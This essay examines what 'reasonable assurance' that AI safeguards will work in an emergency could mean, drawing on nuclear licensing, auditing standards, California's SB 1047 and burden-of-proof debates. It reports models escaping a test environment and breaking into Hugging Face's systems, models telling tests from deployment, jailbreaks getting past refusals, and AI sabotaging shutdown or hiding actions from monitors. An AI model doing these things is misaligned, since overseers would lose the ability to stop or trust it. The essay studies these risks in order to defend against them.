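# Reasonable assurance that AI safeguards will work when needed

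## AI safeguards and the claim that they will work in an emergency

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, put such measures around their products and tell customers and governments that the measures are good enough. Some of these promises concern ordinary use, and anyone with an account can check them: ask the model for help with a nerve agent and see whether it declines. Others concern an emergency that has not yet happened, for instance that the company could stop a dangerous model before it did serious damage. Nobody can check that by trying out the product. The most a regulator can hope for is reasonable assurance, meaning justified high confidence, short of certainty, that a stated claim is true. (Lawyers and auditors use the phrase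 in more exact senses.)

### Refusals, monitoring and shutdown

A refusal is an output in which the model declines a request. Developers train models to refuse, typically by having human raters score the model's answers and adjusting the model towards those that score well. They also write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Some wordings, known as jailbreaks, can still get the model to comply. Putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts. Anyone who has the weights can also train the refusals away, as a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, so this safeguard depends on the developer keeping the weights secure.

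Monitoring means that people or software watch what the model does. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists the places where a developer can look: the hardware, the incoming requests, the model's internal computations, the reasoning steps that some models write out before they answer, and the final output. An alert prevents nothing unless software blocks the output or a person with the authority to intervene reads the alert and does so. People are slower than software and tend to trust an automated system's judgement too readily, which limits what human oversight can add.

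Shutdown mechanisms restrict or stop a model. They exist mainly for hosted models, which run on computers the developer owns or rents and which users reach over the internet. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy that the company cannot shut down. Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would require the largest developers to keep the ability to turn away new requests, cut off users, block suspicious accounts, reduce the model's computing power, disable single capabilities, and, at the extreme, shut the model down completely. They might also have to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version.

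Engineers use the term "demand" for an occasion when a safeguard has to work. The three kinds of safeguard face demands at very different rates. A popular model receives harmful requests constantly, so its developer collects evidence about everyday refusals in normal operation. A demand on the complete shutdown of a model may come once in several years, or never, so the developer has to create evidence about that safeguard through drills, rehearsals in which staff actually operate the mechanism.

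### Why good behaviour today is weak evidence about an emergency

The most obvious difficulty is that emergencies are rare. A developer that has gone two years without a catastrophe has some evidence that catastrophes are uncommon, but hardly any about how its emergency measures would perform in one. Other industries also face this problem and have found partial solutions. Bengio and colleagues write in their 2026 report that mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical reliability threshold, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

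Test conditions also differ from those in an emergency. When engineers test a shutdown procedure on a quiet afternoon, they are rested, the network is working and nobody disputes the instruction. In an emergency, the same engineers may be fighting an intrusion, and the tools they need may run on the systems under attack. Customers will also have reasons to object. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a model's sudden disappearance could disrupt business workflows overnight, and a manager who knows this may hesitate to shut the model down. Even without an emergency, test results carry over to real use less well than one might expect. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about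 the same on standard benchmarks as more reliable models.

The system in use during an emergency is also unlikely to be exactly the one that passed the test. Developers retrain models, connect them to new tools and change the surrounding software, sometimes within weeks, so a test result needs an expiry condition. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. When a model does this, the test may measure behaviour that occurs only in tests.

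Finally, someone may be trying to defeat the safeguard. An average failure rate is informative when a component fails at random, but an attacker looks for an input on which the safeguard fails and then uses it. Developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025 show that prompt injection attacks (inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards) became less successful over that period, but Bengio and colleagues found that attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Those models are now old and the figure should not be applied to current ones, though the point about repeated attempts does not depend on it.

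The adversary can be the AI system itself. According to Anadolu Agency, the events that would allow the US government to issue an order under the AI Kill Switch Act include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down and an AI system concealing its actions from monitors. The bill followed an incident in July 2026 in which experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a shutdown procedure has only been shown to work on a model that does nothing to prevent it, it has not yet been tested against this kind of behavior.

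### What is claimed, how strongly, and by whom

Arguments about AI safeguards often confuse three separate questions. The first is what exactly the developer claims. The second is how strong the evidence must be before anyone accepts the claim, which lawyers call the standard of proof. The third is who must supply the evidence and who loses if it is missing or inconclusive, which is the burden of proof.

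A dispute from June 2026 shows all of them. Anthropic had just released a model, Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours before the release, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of the forbidden abilities. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's understanding was that officials believed they had learned of a way round the safeguards.

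The two positions are compatible. Anthropic had claimed only that no universal jailbreak had been found, which is narrower than claiming that no jailbreak exists, and it had added that perfect resistance is probably not possible at present. The dispute was therefore partly about what Anthropic had claimed and partly about the standard the safeguards had to meet. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the flaw was minor, that competitors' models shared it, and that it should not trigger a commercial blackout. If a government treats any working bypass as disqualifying and a company treats only a broad one as disqualifying, they can reach opposite conclusions from the same demonstration. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and Anthropic complied before disputing the order. If the burden of proof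 had been on the government, it would have had to provide its evidence with the order.

The debate on kill switches also involves confusion about what is being claimed. A company that says "We maintain the technical ability to shut the model down" is claiming to have the equipment, not that the shutdown will work when needed. It can satisfy a legal duty to have the equipment without showing that the shutdown would work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised a related worry in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He expects companies to do only the minimum the law requires, which would leave the public with a false baseline of safety. He also thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law to deal quickly with a real intrusion. That forecast may be wrong, but showing that a switch exists would not refute it.

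### Safety frameworks and safety cases

Developers make their claims mostly in two kinds of document. The first is the frontier safety framework, a company's published rules on which safeguards a dangerous capability requires. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models.) The core of a framework is a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives an example. Suppose a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may keep it at all only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

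Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR. All twelve frameworks included safeguards on deployment, nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve also provided for later revision, so such counts quickly go out of date. Senate Bill 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Bengio and colleagues observe that the frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit quantitative limit on risk.

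A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power used safety cases long before anyone proposed them for AI. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide one into four parts:

- the objective, such as keeping the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million;
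- the argument that the system meets the objective;
- the evidence for each step of that argument;
- the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds.

The developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and someone with authority, such as a board or a regulator, decides. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. Because systems change, the scope of the case can include an expiry condition. In their illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues allow a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software and for a certain amount of further training. Once the system exceeds that margin, the developer must write a new case.

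A framework applies to all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case applies to one system in one setting. More importantly, a developer can follow an inadequate framework to the letter, whereas a safety case has to include the reasons for thinking that following the rules keeps the risk acceptable. It is less certain whether safety cases achieve this in practice. Critics in other industries have long complained that they create false confidence, because a good one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. Adoption among AI developers was still limited in late 2025.

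### A worked example: shutdown within one hour

Suppose the developer of a hosted model claims that it can stop all use of the model within one hour of a justified order. The claim omits most of the information needed to test it, even though the one-hour limit makes it sound precise.

It does not specify which copies. A hosted model runs as many copies, often in several data centres, and the developer's staff may be using more for research. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, and that anyone shutting it down would first have to find all of it. This applies more to AI in general than to a single hosted model, whose weights stay with the developer and its partners unless someone steals them. But even an order to shut down a hosted model can miss copies that run under another product name. Fable 5 and Mythos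 5 shared an underlying model, so an order that named only Fable 5 would have left that model running as Mythos 5. The June order covered both.

It is also unclear what counts as stopping. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report, said Anthropic had told developers that sessions already running on Fable 5 would end in an error, direct requests to it would fail, and new sessions would open on another model. These are separate events, and a one-hour limit could be measured to any of them.

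The time limit also needs a starting point, which depends on whose order counts and who decides whether it is justified. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the order would come from the secretary of Homeland Security, and the company would have to act "as soon as practicable", which sets no specific deadline. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Anthropic received its order at 5:21 pm on a Friday and obeyed while disputing the grounds. Another company might spend the hour consulting its lawyers and later argue that the hour had never begun.

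If the model runs on rented machines or is available through resellers, the developer may also depend on staff at other companies to act in time. A promise by such a company to do so is a third-party commitment, and the one-hour claim is only as reliable as these commitments.

The last question is how often anyone has tried this. The June shutdown was in effect an unplanned drill, in which one developer withdrew two hosted models from every customer at short notice. The models did nothing to interfere, and nobody was attacking the company's systems. One success under those conditions is some evidence for the claim, but much less than the word "can" implies.

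A more complete version of the claim might read: "Within sixty minutes of receiving a written order from a named official, the developer will stop every copy of the model on its own machines and those of its listed cloud providers from processing any requests. The developer has met this limit in unannounced drills every quarter, including some in which its main network was down." This version would still not cover stolen copies or a model that resists shutdown.

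## What "reasonable assurance" means

The phrase "reasonable assurance" is much older than the AI industry. American regulators use it as a standard for licensing nuclear plants, auditors use it in their opinions, and in 2024 California legislators included it in drafts of an AI bill and then removed it. It means less than certainty in all three settings, but they differ in what someone has to be confident about and how much work must support that confidence. A developer that offers "reasonable assurance" that it can shut down a model has therefore not yet made a definite promise.

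### Nuclear licensing: "can and will be taken"

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rewrote its emergency planning rules in August 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island. The central test, in section 50.47(a)(1) of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the NRC to find "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. Judge Ginsburg, in a 1985 appeals court opinion, described this finding as a condition for issuing a reactor's operating licence.

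"Can" concerns capability, meaning that the sirens reach the public, the roads can carry the traffic, and a workable plan exists. "Will" concerns performance, meaning that officials give the order in time and the people with tasks in the plan, many of whom work outside the plant, carry them out. Either can fail without the other, as when a county has enough buses but the drivers stay home, or has willing drivers but too few buses. For an AI shutdown mechanism, "can" means that the command stops the model, and "will" means that the engineer on duty issues the command even though it will cost the company a great deal of money.

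Under the 1980 rule, the commission would apply the test by asking whether the emergency plans were adequate and "capable of being implemented". Cutchin (1980), a lawyer for the NRC's staff, sent the text of the rule to a licensing board that August. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would assess the state and local plans, and the NRC would assess the plant's own. Both criteria are mostly about capability, though the rule also contained requirements that bear on performance, such as specialised training, backup communications, plans kept up to date, and a design objective that officials complete the first warning to the public within 15 minutes of hearing from the plant. But "will" is a prediction about what people do under stress, and reviewing documents supports such a prediction only indirectly. Exercises in which the responders carry out the plan are better evidence.

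The test leaves room for exceptions. Carr (1990), then the NRC's chairman, told a congressional subcommittee that a plant which fails one of the detailed planning standards may still receive a licence if the applicant shows that the deficiency does not matter at that plant, that interim measures make up for it, or that there are other compelling reasons to let the plant operate. Under the 1980 rule, if serious deficiencies at a plant already in operation remained uncorrected for four months, the NRC would decide whether to shut the reactor down or take other enforcement action.

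### Short of certainty, with no number attached

Regulators have openly acknowledged that people can still be harmed when an emergency plan passes the test. In 1986 a lawyer for the company seeking to license the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire wrote a memorandum on what he considered misconceptions about emergency plans. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1986), in a letter to FEMA from its chief hearing counsel, Edward Christenbury, agreed with most of it. No statute or regulation required absolute assurance of perfect safety. The purpose of planning was to reduce the radiation doses people would receive in a range of accidents. No rule set a time limit for evacuation, and planners did not have to design for the worst accident imaginable.

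Christenbury disagreed with the memorandum on one point, its claim that plans need not cope with an early release of radioactivity. He replied that early releases can also occur in accidents well short of the worst case, so they belonged to the spectrum that planners had to cover. His letter was staff advice and did not bind the commission, but his distinction is useful. Someone who claims reasonable assurance may leave out the most extreme emergencies, but not a plausible kind of emergency just because it develops too fast for their plan.

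If "reasonable assurance" means less than 100 per cent, what percentage does it mean? The NRC answered this in a dispute over corroded steel at Oyster Creek, in New Jersey. Oyster Creek was the oldest operating commercial reactor in the United States, and its owner, AmerGen, wanted to run it for another twenty years. A steel shell about 100 feet tall surrounded the reactor vessel. In the 1980s water had leaked into the sand around the lower part of the shell, and the steel had rusted. AmerGen had removed the sand, coated the steel with epoxy and promised to measure its thickness with ultrasound every four years. A coalition of citizens' groups argued that this was not often enough.

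The licensing board that heard the case compared the shell's measured thickness with the minimum it needed, an average of 0.736 inch in the affected region. At that thickness, the shell would fail only under twice the stresses of the accident that the engineers assumed. The lowest average that AmerGen had measured was 0.800 inch, which left a margin of 0.064 inch. The board thought further corrosion unlikely, but any that occurred would remove at most 0.0035 inch a year, or 0.014 inch between two inspections, which is less than a quarter of the margin. The board concluded that the inspection programme, together with the other precautions, provided reasonable assurance that the shell would stay thick enough.

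The groups appealed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, arguing among other things that reasonable assurance required 95 per cent confidence that the steel would not fall below the minimum. The commission rejected this argument in *AmerGen Energy Company, LLC (License Renewal for Oyster Creek Nuclear Generating Station)* (2009), writing that reasonable assurance "is not quantified as equivalent to a 95% (or any other percent) confidence ...". Reasonable assurance rests instead on sound technical judgement about the particular case and on compliance with the regulations. The applicant must show compliance by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not.

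Suppose, for illustration, that the average of 0.800 inch had a standard error of 0.05 inch. The usual one-sided 95 per cent calculation subtracts 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.082 inch, which gives a lower bound of 0.718 inch. The shell would fail at that confidence level because the required thickness is 0.736 inch. The same measurements would support the claim at about 90 per cent confidence, and they would easily be enough to show that the shell was more likely than not to be thick enough.

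The ruling seems to use "more likely than not" as the standard of proof for disputed facts, such as how fast the steel corrodes, and "reasonable assurance" for what those facts must add up to once the board has settled them. If both phrases meant the same thing, reasonable assurance would require odds only slightly better than even, which nobody would accept for a reactor. At Oyster Creek most of the confidence came from conservative engineering: a safety factor of two, a pessimistic corrosion rate, and repeated measurements that would reveal a mistake before it became dangerous.

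The groups then went to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit and lost again, in *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011). The judges saw their task as checking whether substantial evidence supported the commission's finding, and they declined to reweigh that evidence or second-guess technical decisions.

### Reasonable and limited assurance in auditing

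Auditors also avoid a percentage, but they use the phrase as the name for the higher of two grades of assurance. ISAE 3000, the main international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of historical financial information, defines the grades by the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor does enough work to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk, though the result should still be of some use to the reader. Like the NRC, the standard-setters say that absolute assurance is not available.

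Readers can tell from the wording of the conclusion which kind of work the auditor did. Suppose a developer publishes a statement that it met its one-hour shutdown limit in all four drills it held last year. A reasonable assurance conclusion would take a positive form: "In our opinion, the developer's statement about its drills is correct in all material respects." A limited assurance conclusion would take a negative form: "Based on the work we performed, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the statement is materially wrong."

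These two sentences mean different things, though a hurried reader may miss the difference. An auditor can truthfully report having found nothing after examining little, so the value of the second sentence depends almost entirely on what the auditor examined. Before writing the first, the auditor would want to see the system logs from each drill, establish when timing began, and check that there had not been a fifth drill that went badly.

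Both sample conclusions are about past drills, but reasonable assurance is needed that the safeguards will work in a future emergency. Auditors are much more cautious about the future. Under ISAE 3400, the companion standard on financial forecasts, an auditor may report that nothing suggests the assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the forecast, but gives no opinion on whether the forecast will come true. The word "will" in the nuclear test requires exactly that kind of judgement. An auditor's certificate that the drills took place as described is therefore one piece of evidence for reasonable assurance in the nuclear sense, and someone still has to argue from the drills that the safeguards will work in an emergency.

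### Four levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adapts these ideas to companies that develop the most capable models, and proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level measures how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, so an auditor could in principle have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor can see and how much the auditor has to take on trust.

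| Level | Access | Work and evidence | What could still escape the auditor | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The system through its programming interface, in several versions, with the option of turning off safety filters; written statements from the company | Typically a few weeks of tests and limited attacks; a review of documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
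| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the system's internals; samples of logs; safety cases; decision records; past incidents | Months of work; repeating some of the company's own tests; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Expected in early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | All models in full; training data; internal communications about safety | Several years of continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
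| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across the whole infrastructure; physical sites at short notice | Several separate teams; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that the designers of the checks had never thought of | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The paper described AAL-1 as the peak of practice at the time. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It roughly estimated that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

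Brundage and colleagues give an example of an AAL-1 conclusion, again in the auditor's negative form: within a three-week evaluation, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". They concede that work at this level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, because the auditor relies so heavily on what the company says about itself. In the sample conclusion for AAL-2, which is positive, the auditor reports having reproduced the company's internal tests and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure.

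None of the four levels is called "reasonable assurance". It could correspond to AAL-2, the first level at which the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence. However, a financial auditor who gives reasonable assurance is supposed to have looked for material misstatements due to fraud as well as error, while AAL-2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. If the same expectation applies to AI, reasonable assurance lies somewhere between AAL-2 and AAL-3, which is described as making a conclusion highly likely to be true. The best practice of early 2026 fell short of reasonable assurance on either placement.

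The one-hour shutdown claim could be checked differently at each level. An AAL-1 auditor could read the shutdown procedure and ask the person responsible whether it works. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the drill reports with a sample of the underlying logs and interview the engineers who took part. An AAL-3 auditor would have standing access and could watch a drill as it happened, with enough knowledge of the company's computers to notice copies of the model that the drill had left running. An AAL-4 auditor could arrive unannounced and check the machines directly.

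Like a safety case, an audit conclusion needs an expiry condition. Under the paper's proposal, it would lapse automatically when something important it depends on changes, such as the model version or the safety settings. This is easier for financial auditors, because last year's accounts don't change.

### From assurance to care in California

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have legally required safeguards for the largest AI models, including a capability for full shutdown. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the legislature amended it ten times before passing it at the end of August. Earlier drafts required a developer to have a written safety protocol that would provide reasonable assurance that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Critical harm" meant events such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or at least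 $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

In August 2024, after months of objections from AI companies and investors, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" as part of a package of amendments. Wiener said that several of the amendments came from Anthropic, though it is less clear that Anthropic asked for this one. He said he made the change because reasonable care has centuries of common law behind it, in which courts have defined it as the care a reasonable person would have taken. "Reasonable assurance" had no comparable history in liability law, and some critics feared that courts would read it as close to a guarantee.

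The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required the protocol to set out protections and procedures that fulfilled the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to be specific enough for an outsider to easily tell whether the developer had followed it, and from 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court had to interpret either phrase.

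A duty of care is about the developer's conduct. Suppose a company designs its shutdown mechanism well, trains its staff and hires outsiders to attack the system, but the mechanism fails because of a defect that no reasonable engineer would have found. The company has not breached a duty of care. It would still be responsible under a duty to be right about the outcome, which lawyers call strict liability or a warranty.

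Reasonable assurance concerns the evidence for a claim at the time someone has to decide whether to rely on it. A claim can meet the standard and later prove false, just as a well-founded weather forecast can be wrong. But a developer cannot meet the standard through diligence alone. This matters most when the science is immature. If nobody yet knows how to test whether a safeguard would hold in an emergency, a developer that uses the best methods available may well have taken reasonable care, but it cannot give reasonable assurance because the evidence does not exist. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 would have made that lack of evidence the developer's problem, while the final wording would have shifted much of the burden to the public.

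As well as requiring care, the final bill prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm, according to the California Legislature's summary. Because that prohibition depended on the size of the risk, a developer that had studied the risk carefully but underestimated it in good faith would, on its face, still have broken the rule.

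### A careful developer and a careless one

Suppose two developers each claim they can stop their model within an hour. The careful one has taken every precaution customary in the industry, including an outside review of the design, a written record of who may give the order, and staff training. But nobody has ever operated the shutdown mechanism. The careless one has no written procedure or outside review, and its engineers change the system without telling each other. It has held forty drills, though, and the model stopped within an hour each time.

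Under a standard of reasonable care, the careful developer is in the stronger position. Following custom is good evidence of care, but a court can find a whole industry's custom inadequate. It might well ask why the company had never held a drill when drills are affordable. The careless developer has probably fallen short of its duty, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

If the standard is reasonable assurance, the order is probably reversed, with the careless developer ahead. The careful developer has some evidence that its safeguards can work, because a design review catches the errors that the reviewers think of. It has very little evidence that they will work, and the first real attempt might reveal that the emergency password expired last year. The careless developer's drills provide direct evidence for both, at least in conditions like those of the drills.

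The developer's carelessness still matters because it affects how much the drills prove. If nobody wrote down the failures, forty successes may have come from fifty-five attempts. If engineers have rebuilt the system since the last drill, the results apply to a system that no longer exists. And if the same two people ran every drill, the record is little evidence of how the mechanism would perform when both are away. An auditor would need to check all of this before relying on the forty successes. If the record holds up, a regulator who had to trust one of the two mechanisms tomorrow would have better grounds for choosing the careless developer's, but would also have good reason to expect its performance to deteriorate.

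### Whether the phrase can bind anyone

A serious objection is that "reasonable assurance" is so elastic that whoever applies it can reach any conclusion they like. Much in the nuclear history supports this objection. Carr told Congress that the legislative history of the 1980 statute did not specify what level of risk the phrase allowed, and that Congress had deliberately left the standard flexible. He also reported that about 70 licensed plant sites had approved emergency plans, that many of these sites would be difficult to evacuate, and that the authorities had found reasonable assurance in every case. He said that officials had worked with the plants to deal with the difficulties, so this record does not prove that the test was meaningless, but a list of approved sites on which none had failed the test is not reassuring either. The courts have added little precision, because they largely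 defer to the NRC.

Experts with the same evidence can disagree about whether it meets the standard. At Oyster Creek, Anthony Baratta, one of the licensing board's judges, accepted all but one of his colleagues' findings. He disagreed that there was reasonable assurance that the shell would keep its safety factor with inspections every four years, and wanted a more thorough structural analysis first. After the hearing, inspectors found a rust stain and a small blister in the epoxy, and water had again got into parts of the area around the shell. The commission's majority declined to reopen the case because the staff considered the problems minor, but Commissioner Gregory Jaczko would have admitted the new inspection report as evidence.

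Jaczko had already criticised the standard from inside the NRC. In *Stronger Support for State and Local Governments*, a speech to emergency managers, he said that people near nuclear plants often told him an evacuation would take too long, but that no regulation specified how long it should take (Jaczko, 2006). When he asked a panel from industry, government and public interest groups what it meant for a plan to work, they all said it meant protecting public health and safety, which restates the goal without giving a way to tell whether a plan meets it. He said the NRC had requirements for writing and maintaining plans, "but not for what they must be able to accomplish".

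Jaczko's remedy was a "performance-based definition of reasonable assurance". The regulations would state a measurable result, such as a time limit for evacuation, an amount of radiation dose that the plan should prevent, or a maximum dose that anyone may receive, and each community could choose how to achieve it. He also wanted the NRC to repeat its overall finding periodically. The NRC made that finding when it first licensed a plant and did not revisit it, even decades later, unless an exercise exposed a serious deficiency. Jaczko acknowledged that he did not know what the new rules would look like and that he had only one of five votes.

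The proposal answers the objection better than an argument about the meaning of "reasonable" could. At Oyster Creek, the commission refused to name a confidence level, and nobody could say exactly how much assurance was reasonable. But anyone could find out whether the steel was thinner than 0.736 inch, and a measurement below that figure would have been very hard to explain away. A vague standard can constrain a company if a regulator ties it to tests the company could fail. For an AI developer, the regulator might specify how many minutes can pass before the last copy stops, what share of unannounced drills must succeed, and which kinds of system change invalidate old results.

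People can meet a numerical limit at the expense of what it was supposed to measure. Jaczko mentioned preliminary studies suggesting that in some accidents, such as a short puff of radioactivity, people may be safer staying indoors than trying to leave. A strict time limit for evacuation might push officials to evacuate even when staying indoors is safer, whereas a limit on the dose people receive would not. Similarly, a one-hour limit on shutdown would be easy to audit but no use against an intrusion that does its damage in ten minutes. Before setting the limit, a regulator needs an estimate of how quickly the harm would occur.

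## Who must prove it, and how strong the proof must be

A one-hour limit gives a developer and a regulator a specific standard to argue about, but they still need to know which of them must show that the shutdown meets it, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens to the model if the evidence is inconclusive.

### Evidence, persuasion and the default

Lawyers split the burden of proof into a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade whoever is deciding. A regulator also needs a default, a rule for what happens while the evidence is missing or inconclusive. In an ordinary lawsuit, the default follows from the duty to persuade, because a claimant who fails to convince the court loses. Regulation can set the two duties and the default separately. For example, a law might require a developer to send its drill records to a regulator, but let the regulator block a model only after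 proving to a court that the shutdown mechanism does not work. The developer then has to produce the evidence, and the regulator has to persuade the court. Customers keep using the model until the case ends, and by then the developer may have replaced it.

The default matters a great deal for AI because the evidence is often inconclusive. OpenAI adopted one for its own research in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that software monitors models during training and raises an alert when one has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Nobody has to show that the model did anything wrong. With the same alerts and staff, a rule that let training continue until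 someone confirmed a violation would have the opposite result whenever an alert was unclear.

### The argument for putting everything on the developer

*Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, would give the developer both duties. Regulators would list the categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each, and a developer could not go ahead until it had shown that its risks were below those levels. For biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, the paper's illustrative level is 1 in 100,000, though its table does not specify whether that means per year or per model. The paper cites precedents from older industries, such as the requirement that nuclear reactor designers show they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

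Applying the same rule to AI needs a justification other than precedent. The argument is that the developer creates the risk, holds the information, gains from deployment, and may cause irreversible harm. Each premise is open to a good objection.

A developer chooses to build the model, and the people it might harm have usually had no say, so it would be odd to make them prove the danger. But no developer can prove that danger is absent, because someone may always think of an attack that testers haven't tried. Demanding complete proof would amount to a ban. *Affirmative safety* instead requires developers to show that risk is below a stated level, much as the owner of Oyster Creek showed that the steel had a margin without showing that it could never fail. This approach depends on knowing how the system fails. Engineers could work out a maximum rate of corrosion, but nobody has a comparable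 limit for how much a model's behaviour might change in a situation unlike its training. The paper treats poor understanding as a source of risk in its own right, so a developer's ignorance counts against deployment. This is harsh on developers, but otherwise the least understood systems would be the easiest to approve.

The developer also has most of the information. *Affirmative safety* lists evidence from a model's outputs, internal computations and training, along with evidence about the company's security, safety culture and capacity to respond to an emergency. An outsider with an ordinary account can collect only the evidence from outputs. But the science is immature, so the developer may not have the answer either. *Affirmative safety* acknowledges that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety, and that formal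 guarantees for frontier systems were rare. Even so, putting the duty on the developer makes the party with the models, logs and computers responsible for finding better evidence, and that party can probably do it most easily.

A company that judges its own evidence has a large financial stake in the result, which is a reason to make it persuade someone else. But hospitals, researchers and people defending computer networks may all lose something if a useful model arrives six months late, and a developer that waits may fall behind a less careful one. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter rules caused significant costs and delays to its research, and that the extra monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report,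 OpenAI also said that it paused training at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. These are the company's own accounts, and it stands to gain from rules that bind its rivals. Still, competitive disadvantage is a better reason to apply one rule to every developer than to weaken the rule.

Society could let developers deploy first and pay damages later if the harm were reversible, but damages are little use after mass deaths, and the company might not have the money. This is a strong reason to refuse deployment until the developer has made its case. Some official must then have the power to refuse. Unless the criteria for approval are published, the developer cannot know what it has to prove, and the official can be strict with one company and lenient with another. *Affirmative safety* deals with this by making regulators set the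 thresholds, which gives them a burden too.

In a proposal of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards. InfoCom reports that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

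The premises support different conclusions. Because the developer holds the information, it should produce the evidence. Its financial interest is a reason to make it persuade someone independent. Only the risk of irreversible harm justifies delaying a launch when the evidence is unclear. A developer whose model could cause only reversible harm might therefore have to publish its test results but not need anyone's permission to launch.

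### Rough commitments now

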